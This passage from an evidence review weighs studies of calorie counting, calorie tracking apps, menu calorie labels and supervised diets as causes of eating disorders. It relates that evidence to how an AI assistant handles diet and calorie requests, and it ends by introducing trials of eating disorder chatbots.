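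The ratios seem less dramatic alongside the absolute risk. About 22 in every 1,000 girls developed an eating disorder in a year. Roughly 8% of the girls dieted severely and 60% moderately. Combining these figures with the ratios gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 200 for girls who did not diet, 1 in 45 for moderate dieters and 1 in 12 for severe dieters. These estimates are rough because the published ratios are adjusted for other factors.

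On the same figures, nearly two-thirds of the new cases would come from the moderate dieters, because there were far more of them, even though their individual risk was much lower. If the pattern among these girls holds for an assistant's users, an assistant that refused only extreme diets would miss most of the dieters who later become ill. But about 98% of moderate dieters did not develop an eating disorder in a given year, so it would be wrong to treat each of them as likely to become ill.

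In a larger and longer American study, Neumark-Sztainer, Larson and Loth followed 2,287 people from an earlier Project EAT group, who joined in 1999 and answered a follow-up survey about ten years later. Those who dieted or had disordered eating as teenagers were generally more likely to report the same behaviours as young adults, so teenage dieting may not be just a passing phase. But this persistence is not evidence that dieting caused an eating disorder, because whatever led someone to diet at 15 may still affect them at 25.

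Severe dieting may also be an early stage of the illness. A girl who is about to meet the criteria for anorexia will usually have been restricting for months, and a survey during those months would record her as a severe dieter even though her dieting was already a symptom. This problem is smaller for moderate dieters, so the fivefold ratio is probably better evidence about ordinary diets than the eighteenfold one. Psychiatric symptoms also predicted new eating disorders in Patton and colleagues' study, independently of dieting, and the girls with the most symptoms had nearly seven times the risk.

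Supervised diets have given more reassuring results, though the people who take part in them also differ from these schoolgirls.

### What the order of events leaves open

If tracking came before the symptoms, the symptoms can't have caused it. A third factor, or confounder, may still have caused both, and body dissatisfaction is the most obvious candidate.

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 young people who have no symptoms at the start. Of these, 200 are very dissatisfied with their bodies. Half of that group tracks calories, compared with 100 of the other 800. Over the next four years, 20% of the dissatisfied group and 5% of everyone else develop disordered eating, and tracking has no effect on anyone's risk.

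| | Trackers who develop disordered eating | Non-trackers who develop disordered eating |
|---|---|---|
| Very dissatisfied | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 5 of 100 (5%) | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| All | 25 of 200 (12.5%) | 55 of 800 (6.9%) |

The trackers have 1.8 times the risk of the non-trackers, and in every case the tracking came first. The difference disappears when people with the same level of body dissatisfaction are compared. This comparison requires measuring body dissatisfaction accurately before anyone starts tracking. Hahn and colleagues adjusted for earlier disordered behaviours and body mass index, but not for body dissatisfaction.

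However, confounding can explain only a limited increase in risk. In the example, dissatisfaction is four times as common among trackers as among non-trackers and multiplies the risk of disordered eating by four, but the resulting ratio is only 1.8. A single yes-or-no factor can never produce a ratio larger than either of these two multipliers. To explain all of Patton and colleagues' fivefold ratio, body dissatisfaction would have to be more than five times as common among moderate dieters as among girls who did not diet, and would also have to raise the risk more than fivefold. The first condition would be impossible if even a quarter of the girls who did not diet were dissatisfied.

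Body dissatisfaction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results on dieting, although several factors together, or an illness that had already begun, could explain much more of them. It could far more easily explain the evidence on apps, which rests mainly on one significant result in 138 people. A modest difference in how they felt about their bodies in 2018 could have produced that result.

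## Experiments that assign people to count calories or see calorie figures

If confounding explains most of the link between calorie tracking and eating disorder symptoms, the link should largely disappear when people are randomly assigned to track or not, and so far it has. Moody and colleagues found three trials that randomly assigned people to use a tracker or not, and the tracker didn't make symptoms worse on average in any of them. But only two of the three involved counting calories, and both were too small to detect a rare harm.

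### One month of MyFitnessPal

Hahn, Kaciroti and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App*, tested whether calorie counting raises the risk of an eating disorder in young women. They emailed a random sample of women at the University of Michigan and screened those who replied. *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, a later analysis of the same participants, reports that 411 women were eligible and that the researchers invited 201, then dropped one because of a departure from the protocol. One group logged food and drink in MyFitnessPal for a month, while the control group had no assigned task.

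In the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2019) reproduces, the researchers predicted that eating disorder risk would increase more among the women who tracked. The two registered main outcomes, both measured after 30 days, were the EDE-QS, a 12-question short form of the EDE-Q that covers the past seven days, and SCOFF, a screening test with five yes-or-no questions. The researchers submitted the registration almost five months after the first woman had enrolled. This is less worrying because the results did not confirm their prediction.

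They found no difference in disordered eating between the groups. Moody and colleagues list 192 participants and give the effect as −0.04, close to zero. Women who used the app had lower odds of fasting (odds ratio 0.47), limiting what they ate (0.55) and exercising compulsively (0.61), and higher odds of binge eating (1.51). None of these differences was significant, and nobody in either group reported purging.

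The odds ratios are much less informative than the average score. Moody and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them, but the intervals could be wide. For example, if 14 of 96 women in the app group had binged, compared with 10 of 96 in the control group, the odds ratio would be about 1.5, with an interval from about 0.6 to 3.5. That range includes both a large reduction in the odds of bingeing and a tripling of them.

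The estimate for the average score is more precise. With about 96 women in each group, a trial can estimate a difference in averages to within roughly 0.28 standard deviations, or slightly better after adjusting for starting scores. A medium average effect (d = 0.5) is therefore unlikely, as is one close to the 0.9 gaps in the surveys, but a small effect (d = 0.2) remains possible. Moody and colleagues judged this the only controlled study in their review with enough participants to detect a difference between groups. Even so, the data do not support the claim in the trial's full title that the app "has no effect".

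Like Aslanova and colleagues' study, the trial tested a milder task than dieting. The registered instruction was to track food and drink for a month, with no mention of losing weight. Someone who gets a calorie target from an assistant may diet for much longer.

### A year in a weight-loss programme

The other trial of MyFitnessPal did involve losing weight. *Self-monitoring has no adverse effect on disordered eating in adults seeking treatment* (Jospe, Brown and colleagues, 2018) analysed a trial of 250 adults in New Zealand with a body mass index of 27 or more. Their average age was about 44, and about three-fifths were women. Everyone had one 30- to 45-minute session of diet and exercise advice. The researchers then assigned each person to MyFitnessPal, daily weighing, short monthly appointments, monitoring their own hunger, or a control group with no monitoring. According to Moody and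 colleagues, the MyFitnessPal group was assigned to use the app for 15 weeks, spread over the year.

After 12 months, 169 people completed the EDE-Q, including 36 of the 50 assigned to the app and 35 of the 48 in the control group. The table compares two of the monitoring groups with the control group, after adjustment for starting scores and other characteristics. Positive numbers mean worse symptoms with monitoring.

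| EDE-Q score (0 to 6) | MyFitnessPal: difference (95% confidence interval) | Daily weighing: difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Global | −0.03 (−0.40 to 0.34) | 0.13 (−0.23 to 0.48) |
| Dietary restraint | −0.24 (−0.85 to 0.37) | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.98) |
| Eating concern | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.59) | 0.02 (−0.32 to 0.36) |
| Shape concern | 0.01 (−0.49 to 0.50) | 0.00 (−0.50 to 0.50) |
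| Weight concern | 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | 0.29 (−0.12 to 0.70) |

For the app, the interval for the global score largely rules out an average rise of more than about a third of a point, which is reassuring about middle-aged adults with a high body weight. Most of the subscale intervals are wider, and the one for daily weighing and dietary restraint includes a rise of almost a full point.

Dietary restraint rose in every group over the year, including the control group, where it went from 0.88 to 1.49, most likely because everyone had received diet advice and some followed it. The control group's global score fell slightly over the same period, so these people were restricting more without becoming more worried about food or their bodies. This helps in interpreting the surveys, which count higher restraint among app users as a worse symptom.

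The reassuring result may be less reliable than the intervals suggest. Almost a third of the participants dropped out, and people who react badly to tracking may be the first to leave, as two of the 26 women in Aslanova and colleagues' study did. Dropout was nearly the same in the app and control groups (28% and 27%), but different kinds of people may have left each group. The EDE-Q covers only the previous 28 days, so the final survey would have missed symptoms that worsened while someone was using the app in month three and then improved.

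It is also unclear how much the participants tracked. Moody and colleagues rated adherence in this trial as low. The trial's main report, *The Effect of Different Types of Monitoring Strategies on Weight Loss* (2017), covered weight, and Jospe and colleagues note that no monitoring group differed significantly from the control group on that either. If the app barely changed how people ate, it had little opportunity to harm them. In that case, the trial is good evidence about recommending an app to such patients, many of whom will soon stop using it, but weaker evidence about daily use.

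People with more symptoms may also follow the instructions more closely. In a 12-week weight-loss programme that Moody and colleagues describe, participants who had binged more severely beforehand completed more of the assigned food and weight monitoring (a correlation of 0.25). A trial's average result may therefore mostly reflect people who hardly tracked, while the most vulnerable participants tracked the most.

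Jospe and colleagues' trial is most informative about binge eating. Over half of the participants reported at least one binge in the 28 days before the trial, and more than a quarter binged regularly, so many were vulnerable users even though they had joined to lose weight. Among those who finished, the number who binged regularly fell from 10 to 9 of 36 in the app group and from 11 to 7 of 35 in the control group. The final rate was 5 percentage points higher in the app group, but the interval around that difference runs from about 14 points lower to 24 points higher. The researchers did not separately analyse the people who were bingeing at the start. Their conclusion that such tools appear safe for people who are "otherwise healthy" is reasonable for average symptoms, but it doesn't establish whether the tools are safe for those who binge. They also advise caution because the groups were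 small.

### Other trials and the pooled evidence

The third trial that Moody and colleagues found, by Gittus and colleagues (2020), involved 262 women at an Australian university. Some wore a Fitbit, a wristband that tracks steps and other activity, for 10 days. These women were less likely than the control group to report dietary restraint or binge eating, and the groups did not differ in body satisfaction or dependence on exercise.

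This result deserves little weight. Moody and colleagues judged the randomisation inadequate and noted that the researchers did not conceal which group the next participant would join, so the groups may have differed from the start. Such a difference seems a more likely explanation than a step counter reducing binges within 10 days. Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence about diet advice, because Fitbit users mainly try to exceed a step count, whereas people given a calorie target try to stay under it.

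A meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues looked more broadly at self-monitoring of weight, food and exercise. Moody and colleagues report that it found no association between self-monitoring and disordered eating symptoms in the general population. Roth and colleagues warn that averaging across everyone may hide an association in people at high risk.

Simple arithmetic supports the warning. *Examining use of restaurant nutrition information among adults living in England* cites a survey in South London in which 10.1% of adults showed disordered eating. If tracking raised the EDE-Q scores of that tenth of the population by one point and didn't affect anyone else's, the average would rise by 0.1 points, which is well within Jospe and colleagues' interval. If scores varied as much as they did in that trial, a new trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting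 that rise, or somewhat fewer with adjustment for starting scores.

More recent work has not filled the gap. Savian Colvero de Oliveira and colleagues found no sign of harm from a year of self-weighing, and suggest that limited and unobtrusive reminders help to make monitoring safe. But their analysis compares people in a trial by how closely they kept to self-weighing, which participants decided for themselves, so the comparison was not randomized. Someone who found the scales upsetting would probably have used them less.

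*Sustained Effects of Brief Electronic Self-monitoring as an Early Intervention for Eating*, a thesis at Emory University, reports a trial of 90 women who already had concerns about eating and weight. For three weeks, half used an app to record their food and half used it to record their appetite, meaning how hungry or full they felt. Binge eating, concern about shape, the intention to diet and body mass index fell by similar amounts in both groups.

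In this trial, recording food was not clearly worse than recording appetite over three weeks. The trial cannot show whether recording food helps women at risk, because it had no group that recorded nothing. People tend to join such studies when their symptoms are worse than usual, and many would have improved anyway. The trial also tested food records as an early treatment, which differ from a calorie target for losing weight.

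### Whom the trials left out

The Michigan trial excluded women who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, who had a medical condition that affected what they ate, or who had tracked their diet in the past year. It also excluded anyone with an average EDE-QS score of 2 or more. *Social media use and weight bias internalization* specifies that this was the mean across questions. Each of the 12 questions is scored from 0 to 3, so the cut-off equals a total of 24 out of 36.

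That is a high cutoff. Prnjak, Mitchison and colleagues (2020) found in *Further development of the 12-item EDE-QS* that the best threshold for detecting a probable eating disorder was a total of 15, or about 1.2 per item. At that threshold, the questionnaire identified 83% of the people who said they had an eating disorder and correctly screened out 85% of those who said they did not. They published the threshold after the Michigan trial had ended, so the trial's researchers could not have used it. A woman with a total of 20 and no diagnosis could have joined the trial, although she would screen positive at the 2020 threshold.

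The trial therefore excluded almost all women with a diagnosis or the most severe symptoms. It probably included some women with milder or unrecognised problems, since so many people with eating disorders never seek help. But there can't have been many of them in a sample of 200, so any effect on them would barely change the average. *Participant food tracking in psychiatric ketogenic metabolic therapy*, an article on whether psychiatric patients on a ketogenic diet should log their food, notes that the trial's researchers acknowledged their low-risk sample might explain the absence of an effect.

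Excluding women who had recently tracked calories makes for a cleaner experiment, but it also leaves out many of the women most drawn to calorie counting, who had probably tried it already. They are the people who install such apps, or ask an assistant for a calorie target, without being told to. Jospe and colleagues suggest that their results conflict with the surveys for the same reason, because younger adults who choose to monitor themselves may be more susceptible than heavier adults whom researchers ask to do it.

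ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Self weighing an ecological momentary assessment*, the registration for a trial of daily self-weighing in 55 young women, also excludes anyone with a past or current eating disorder and anyone who answers yes to three or more SCOFF questions. These exclusions are presumably ethical, but they mean that "no effect in randomised trials" applies to a population from which the researchers had removed most of the people they were worried about.

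Researchers can partly make up for this by testing whether an effect grows with symptoms or with a trait such as perfectionism, but the evidence from such tests is unsettled. Moody and colleagues report that rumination about food made no difference in Berry and colleagues' study. *Participant food tracking in psychiatric ketogenic metabolic therapy* reports that rumination did change the link between tracking and concerns about weight and shape in what appears to be the same study.

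### What an absence of cases can rule out

If 100 people count calories for a month and none starts purging, the true rate could still be well above zero. If each person independently has a 1% chance of starting, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so more than a third of such trials would miss a harm that affects one user in a hundred. If each person's chance is 3%, the chance of seeing no cases is just under 5%. By the usual convention, then, a result of zero in 100 rules out only rates above about 3%.

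In general, zero cases among n people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. This approximation works well when n is more than about 30.

| People observed, with no cases | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 36 (the MyFitnessPal group in Jospe and colleagues' trial) | 8% |
| 100 (roughly the app group in Michigan) | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Nobody in the first group reported making themselves vomit, and nobody in the Michigan study reported purging of any kind. Those results rule out a common harm but not one that affects 1% of users, or 10,000 of every million people who count calories.

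It is harder still to show that a rare harm is more common with an app than without one. If 1% of people would start purging without the app and 2% with it, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No trial of calorie counting has been close to that size.

At the rate found among the schoolgirls studied by Patton and colleagues, a group of 96 would produce about 0.2 new eating disorders in a month, or 0.4 if the risk doubled. The Michigan trial therefore had almost no chance of showing whether calorie counting starts eating disorders, whichever women it had recruited. But it is good evidence on whether a month of counting raises symptoms on average in women at low risk.

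### Calorie figures on menus

Researchers can't ethically tell people with eating disorders to count calories, but they can show them menus that list calories. Since April 2022, businesses in England with 250 or more employees have had to print the calorie content of each dish sold in their restaurants, cafés and takeaways. Brealey, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Does menu calorie labelling cause or exacerbate eating disorders?*, describe the rule as part of the government's strategy against obesity. Parts of the United States, Canada and Australia introduced similar rules earlier. Eating disorder charities objected that labels could harm people who are ill or in recovery.

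Haynos and Roberto (2017) tested this in an online experiment that randomly assigned 716 women to see a restaurant menu with or without calorie figures. The women chose a meal and completed the EDE-Q, a questionnaire on eating disorder symptoms. Across the whole range of scores, the labels affected women with more symptoms no differently from women with fewer.

The results changed when the researchers grouped the women by probable disorder. With calorie figures on the menu, women whose answers met the criteria for anorexia or bulimia chose meals with fewer calories, and those whose answers met the criteria for binge eating disorder chose meals with more. *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks*, a review of whether drinks should carry similar labels, points out that the subgroups were small.

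The two results are compatible. A group of 40 women with high EDE-Q scores could include 20 with anorexia, who order a fifth less because of the figures, and 20 with binge eating disorder, who order a fifth more. Their average order would stay about the same. A score that adds up the severity of symptoms doesn't separate disorders that push behaviour in opposite directions. The trials of calorie-tracking apps used the same kind of score, so their averages could also hide opposite effects.

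For a woman with anorexia, ordering less is plausibly harmful. The larger orders by women with binge eating disorder are harder to interpret. These women may have felt that their diet was already ruined, or they may have rejected the rule that the lowest calorie count is best, which might even be healthy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also classified the women by their own answers to a questionnaire. They chose from a menu on a screen and ate nothing, so the experiment didn't capture the effects of hunger, companions at the table or guilt after eating.

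Other evidence on labels is weaker. Several surveys cited in *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks* found that people with disordered eating use nutrition labels more than others do, but here too the illness may lead people to use the labels. In another survey that the review cites, close to half of the American college students thought that cafeteria labels could worsen existing eating disorders, but this is mostly an opinion about other people. In *Maybe a little bit of guilt isn’t so bad for the overall*, a study of young adults' experiences with labels, the researchers found some concern about disordered eating and called for studies that measure it before and after labels appear.

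Trompeter, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of out-of-home nutrition labelling on people with eating disorders*, searched eight databases and combined findings from experiments, surveys and interviews. In the interviews, people with eating disorders described fixating on calorie figures and changing what they ordered because of them. These accounts make harm credible and fit what Eikey's participants described with calorie-tracking apps, but they don't show how many people the labels affect or whether the effect lasts beyond the meal.

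### From a menu label to an assistant's answer

When an assistant tells a user how many calories are in a burger, it gives the same kind of information as a menu label, so Haynos and Roberto's experiment applies almost directly. The main difference is that the user asked. Someone who wants the figure badly enough to ask can usually find it elsewhere, so withholding it may have less effect than removing a menu label would.

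An AI assistant's answer is most like a labelled menu when it gives calorie figures the user didn't ask for. A user recovering from an eating disorder may request a lasagne recipe and receive one with the calories per portion at the bottom. They may have been trying to avoid that number, and the assistant could have left it out with almost no effect on the recipe.

A daily calorie target is much less like a menu label. A label gives the calories in one dish and leaves the choice to the diner. The English rules also require a general reference figure, but it is the same for everyone. A target from an assistant limits everything the person eats. It is calculated from their own height, weight and goal, and they may apply it at every meal for months. It resembles the limit in a calorie-tracking app, which users in several interview studies treated as a rule. If a plain label can reduce what women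 with anorexia choose from a menu, a personal target could plausibly have a larger effect, but no experiment has compared the two.

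## Dieting and food records under clinical supervision

Clinics have long given people personal calorie targets, and many researchers have measured eating disorder symptoms before and after the diets. On average, the symptoms fall. This is the best evidence against the claim that diet advice in itself causes eating disorders, because the clinics told participants to eat less, sometimes much less, for months. But nearly all the participants were overweight, and professionals saw many of them regularly while they dieted.

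### Average changes in weight-loss programmes

Much of this research comes from a group in Sydney. *Treatment of obesity, with a dietary component, and eating disorder risk* (2019), a review led by Hiba Jebeile, covers 36 studies of 2,589 children and adolescents. After treatment, binge eating had fallen by 0.59 standard deviations, bulimic symptoms by 0.33 and the drive for thinness by 0.17. According to *Intersection between Eating Disorders and Obesity in Youth*, which summarises the same review, overall eating disorder risk had hardly changed after treatment (−0.10, p = 0.32) but was lower at later follow-up (−0.31) in the six studies that measured it.

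The results for adults are similar. *Eating disorder risk during behavioral weight management in adults* (Jebeile, Libesman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 randomised trials with 6,337 participants. Overall eating disorder symptoms fell a little (−0.27), which amounted to 0.22 points in the trials that used the EDE-Q. Binge eating fell more (−0.66). No group in any trial got worse on average on either measure.

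These trials were randomised, but most compared one weight-loss programme with another, so the figures are before-and-after changes. Some participants would have improved anyway. Only four of the 49 trials had an untreated group, too few for the reviewers to pool results comparing overall symptoms with and without a programme.

A later review, *The impact of weight loss interventions on disordered eating symptoms* (Tsompanaki, Koutoukidis and colleagues, 2025), partly fills this gap. It covered 38 studies of 3,364 adults. The improvement in symptoms from before to after the programmes was very large (−1.47), but about half of the studies recruited people with an eating disorder, and some treated the disorder at the same time. In the seven trials that compared a programme with little or no treatment, the difference in symptoms was −0.49 (confidence interval −0.93 to −0.04).

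Even that result is less certain than it appears. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.0035, but the confidence interval implies one about ten times larger. In three of the seven trials the control group took a placebo, so a weight-loss drug may explain some of the benefit. The few comparisons that continued after treatment ended found no remaining difference (0.10, interval −0.46 to 0.65). There is therefore fairly good evidence that supervised programmes don't worsen average symptoms, but weaker evidence that they improve them.

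Presnell and Stice (2003) randomly assigned 82 women to a six-week low-calorie diet or a waiting list. Bulimic symptoms fell in the dieters compared with the women on the waiting list. Because assignment was random, differences that existed before the trial can't easily explain this result, as they might in the cohort studies of teenagers who dieted on their own. But the trial was short and too small to reveal a rare harm.

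### Fast Track to Health

The most detailed evidence on adolescents comes from Fast Track to Health, an Australian trial that put teenagers with obesity on strict diets for a year. Some clinicians tried to stop it. Quartz's *Diet culture is so pervasive that some doctors are risking teens’ health* describes an ethics complaint by Louise Adams, a clinical psychologist, co-signed by 28 other health experts. The Butterfly Foundation (2019), an eating disorder charity, objected to testing the approach in the age group at greatest risk. The Conversation's *Getting teens to follow strict diets in the Fast Track trial* reports that the investigators said participants' health and mental wellbeing were their first priority and promised to work with the critics.

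The trial enrolled 141 adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had obesity and at least one related complication, such as high blood pressure. All spent four weeks on a very low-energy diet. Half then severely restricted their eating on three days a week and ate healthily without a limit on the other four, while the rest followed a moderate daily target. According to *Dietary restraint, binge eating and adherence* (House, Lister and colleagues, 2026), the investigators excluded anyone with a current diagnosis of an eating disorder and referred them for help. Adolescents with symptoms but no current diagnosis could take part, and half of the participants reported binge eating at the start.

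Average EDE-Q scores fell from about 2.4 to 1.8 within four weeks and were still at that level after a year, as Jebeile, Baur and colleagues (2024) report in *Symptoms of Depression, Eating Disorders, and Binge Eating in Adolescents With Obesity*. Scores were almost identical on the two diets. Dietary restraint rose during the first four weeks, as expected on a diet, and was back near its starting level by the end. House and colleagues found no link between rises in restraint and binge eating at four or 16 weeks. At 52 weeks they found a modest link on one of the two restraint questionnaires (a correlation of 0.35), but it could be due to chance because they ran several such tests.

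Of the 141 adolescents, 92 finished the trial and completed the final questionnaire. The table compares their EDE-Q scores at the beginning and end with 2.7, the trial's cut-off for eating disorder risk.

| | Below the cut-off at the end | At or above it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off at the start | 51 | 8 |
| At or above it at the start | 25 | 8 |

Three times as many people moved from above the cut-off to below it as moved the other way, but eight of the 59 who began below it (14%) ended above it. On a separate scale, binge eating worsened in ten of the 92 people.

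These counts may overstate the harm. Staff looked into the eight cases and found that four already had a psychological condition and were getting help or had a referral for it. The other four showed no obvious disordered eating. Some adolescents had also misread the questions, for example by reporting vomiting caused by migraines.

But the table also leaves out the worst outcome, in which one adolescent developed atypical anorexia, with excessive restriction and rapid weight loss, and left the trial at week 22. Another left at week 14 after earlier worries about body image returned. Of the 141 adolescents, 17 (12%) needed support or a referral for depression, disordered eating or both.

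One new eating disorder among 141 people is a rate of 0.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. It isn't clear that the diet caused this case. At the rate Patton and colleagues found in Australian schoolgirls, which included milder illness, about 1.5 of the 70 girls in the trial would have developed an eating disorder that year anyway. The case also arose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when symptoms were rising among adolescents generally. Fast Track compared two diets and had no untreated group, so it can't show whether dieting itself changes the risk.

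### The dispute over a harmed minority

Clinicians who distrust the reassuring averages object, as Roth and colleagues did about self-monitoring, that an average can hide harm to a few people. If nine in ten participants improve by 0.7 points on the EDE-Q and one in ten gets worse by a full point, the average still improves by about 0.5 points, nearly as much as in Fast Track.

A minority of adults may develop new symptoms while dieting under clinical supervision. In their review of adult trials, Jebeile and colleagues found four that reported how many participants developed new symptoms, and the rates ranged from 0% to 6.5%. In one trial, seven of the 114 people who were not bingeing at the start were doing so a year later. In another, nine people who started without binge eating disorder later met the criteria for it, although none did so at all three later assessments. Of the 36 people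 who had the disorder when that trial began, 34 no longer had it after 18 months. Jebeile and colleagues also cite two older studies, from a review of restrictive diets, in which 10–15% of people without binge eating at the start developed it.

Most trials measured binge eating, so they would have missed dangerous restriction in people who did not binge. Higher weight does not protect against restriction. *Youth with severe obesity do not demonstrate increased eating disorder symptoms* cites a study of adolescents seeking treatment for restrictive eating disorders in which 37% had previously been above the 85th percentile for weight.

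However, the share of people who get worse during a programme doesn't measure the share it harms, because symptoms come and go and some people on waiting lists get worse too. Only one trial in the adult review had both a programme group and a waiting-list group and counted the people who binged in each. The number fell from 14 to 6 in the programme group and rose from 8 to 9 in the waiting-list group. If programmes help most people and harm a few, changes in score should usually vary more among participants than among people on a waiting list. Testing this requires each person's scores, which published averages don't provide.

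The Eating Disorders In weight-related Therapy (EDIT) Collaboration is gathering those individual scores. According to its protocol, *Eating disorders in weight-related therapy (EDIT)*, it plans to look for characteristics at the start of a programme that predict whose symptoms change. Melville, Jebeile and colleagues (2026) report in *A systematic mapping review of individual participant factors* that 42 of 106 eligible trials have shared their data. They describe what those trials measured but have not yet reported who got worse.

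Their inventory suggests that some vulnerable groups will be hard to find. Only 20 of the 46 datasets recorded whether someone had a history of eating disorders, and 13 recorded past dieting or weight-loss attempts. None recorded secret eating. All the trials that shared data had chosen to measure eating disorder symptoms, so their staff may have been more alert to problems than staff elsewhere.

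Researchers disagree about whether to screen people for eating disorders before helping them lose weight. Tsompanaki and colleagues say their results show that screening is not essential, and they argue that it costs money and delays treatment. In their review, people who began with an eating disorder improved the most. Jebeile and colleagues recommend screening for a history of eating disorders and watching for new symptoms.

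Jebeile and colleagues make the stronger case, at least for people outside a clinic. Most of the studies in the other review either recruited people with an eating disorder or excluded them, and only four took people regardless of diagnosis. The participants with a disorder mainly had binge eating disorder, and all were overweight. These results can't show that skipping screening is safe when a person asking for a diet might have anorexia.

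### Food records in therapy

Clinicians who treat eating disorders often ask patients to write down everything they eat, but these records are quite different from those kept in the calorie-tracking apps that have drawn complaints. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), one of the main treatments for eating disorders, uses self-monitoring to help patients understand and change their eating. *Apps and eating disorders* (Fairburn and Rothwell, 2015) distinguishes this use from tracking symptoms to see whether they are improving.

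In enhanced CBT, the form of the therapy that Fairburn developed, the process works roughly like this:

1. The patient records each meal, snack or binge as soon as possible after it happens, with the time and place. They also note any purging, and what they were thinking and feeling.
2. They normally leave out calories. Many patients already count them obsessively, and the treatment tries to loosen their hold. The therapist also doesn't need a total to see that a binge followed a long gap without food or an argument.
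3. The therapist and patient go through the record together at each session and look for what sets off a binge or a period of restriction.
4. The patient starts eating planned meals and snacks at regular times. The record now shows whether they are managing this, and where it breaks down.
5. The therapist weighs the patient about once a week, and they plot the result on a graph. The patient agrees not to weigh themselves at home, and learns to judge the trend over several weeks instead of reacting to one reading.

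A calorie-tracking app records how much someone eats but not the circumstances, and it treats eating less than the limit as success. In a CBT food record, by contrast, a skipped lunch is a problem to discuss. The usefulness of food records in therapy is therefore weak evidence that calorie tracking is safe, and harm from calorie tracking is weak evidence against food records. If an assistant helps someone keep a food diary, the effect may depend on which kind of diary it is.

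The food records used in therapy have been hard to reproduce in software. Fairburn and Rothwell searched the app stores in 2014 and found 39 apps meant for people with eating disorders, four of which focused on recording food. They entered three patients' real records into each of the four. None worked well for analysing eating as CBT requires, mainly because it was hard to look back over the day so far. They rated half of the 24 apps that gave advice as poor, and some of that advice was potentially harmful.

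### A food-record app without a therapist

Recovery Record was by far the most popular of those apps, with 361,000 downloads. It was designed to support treatment, but many people use it alone. *Comparing a Tailored Self-Help Mobile App With a Standard Self-Monitoring App* (Tregarthen, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 3,294 American users to one of two versions. None of them was getting weekly treatment from a specialist, and most had severe symptoms.

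Both versions asked users to record meals and symptoms in a format based on CBT. The tailored version also sorted people into five groups by their symptoms and gave each group its own eight-week programme. Every week, users reviewed their progress and chose new goals and coping skills from a list. For example, someone who restricted their eating might choose to notice and record what triggered the restriction.

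The main outcome was an improvement of at least half a standard deviation on the EDE-Q. After eight weeks, 62% of the tailored group and 55% of the standard group had improved that much, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). On a secondary outcome, 53% of the tailored group reached a score close to the community average, compared with 31% of the standard group. This difference is hard to reconcile with the average improvement, which was about one point in both groups.

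The bigger problem is that only 577 people, 17.5% of those randomised, provided data at eight weeks. People who felt worse may have stopped using the app. If everyone without a recorded remission was still ill, the remission rates would be about 8% and 4%. The true rates are probably between these figures and the published ones. Tregarthen co-founded and owns shares in the company that makes the app, but researchers at Stanford University did the analysis independently.

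The trial also can't show that recording food helped, because both groups did it. Not everyone improved. Among those who answered at eight weeks, the score had risen in 39 of 250 people in the tailored group (16%) and 47 of 238 in the standard group (20%). Any increase counted, so many of those rises could be trivial.

A further 123 people, nearly 4% of everyone randomised, had to leave the study after reporting dizziness, fainting, a hospital admission or suicidal thoughts. The illness, not the app, may well have caused these problems, but they show how sick some people are when they turn to software without a clinician.

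### What supervision adds

Jebeile and colleagues suspect that Fast Track went well because trained staff saw the participants so often. They say a prescribed diet seems less risky with that support than without it. The table compares the trial's safeguards, as described by Jebeile and colleagues and by House and colleagues, with what an assistant can do by itself.

| Safeguard | Fast Track | An assistant asked for a diet |
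|---|---|---|
| Screening | Excluded current eating disorders and gave everyone a symptom questionnaire | Can ask, but relies on the user's answer |
| Weight | Staff measured it | The user types it in |
| Follow-up | 13 appointments with a dietitian and nine calls or messages in a year | Happens only if the user comes back |
| Watching for warning signs | Dietitians checked for disordered eating at every appointment | Limited to what the user writes |
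| Stopping | Moved people to weight maintenance when they reached a healthy weight or their goal, and withdrew two who became unwell | Can advise stopping, but the user can carry on |
| Further help | Paediatrician and psychologist available | Can suggest seeing someone |

Tsompanaki and colleagues point out that supervised programmes usually teach regular, structured eating and avoid extreme rules, which may keep people out of the cycle of strict dieting, lapse and stricter dieting. An AI assistant can give that advice as well as a leaflet can. Psychological treatment may not be crucial, since *Components of Adolescent Behavioural Interventions With Eating Disorder Outcomes* found mental health strategies in only 17% of the programmes it examined.

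Regular contact is much harder to replace. Fast Track's dietitians identified seven adolescents, all girls, who needed extra support. Three were restricting or had become rigid about food while losing weight fast, and two of the three had stopped menstruating. The dietitians identified different people from those flagged by the questionnaires, partly because the EDE-Q doesn't cover rigidity or a fixation on calories and weight. An assistant that asked a few screening questions at the start would probably miss some of the same people.

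Nobody has shown that supervision is what makes these diets safe. Showing this would take a trial of the same diet with and without supervision. The closest comparison is in the adult review, where binge eating changed by similar amounts in full programmes and in minimal ones, such as those that gave people a booklet. Only four groups received a minimal programme, so the review could easily have missed a real difference.

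Supervision can also limit harm that it fails to prevent. The adolescent who developed atypical anorexia had already switched to a weight-maintenance plan, when most appointments were online, but kept restricting food. The dietitians noticed, and the trial's staff ended the diet and arranged mental health care. Someone following the same diet from an assistant might have nobody checking whether they had stopped.

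## Trials of chatbots built for people with eating disorders

Several research groups have built chatbots to do part of a clinician's work with people who have an eating disorder or are at risk of one. Three of these chatbots have been through randomised trials that measured eating disorder symptoms or worry about weight. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) tested Tessa, a scripted chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which generates its replies. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025) tested ED ESSI, a scripted session for patients waiting for treatment.

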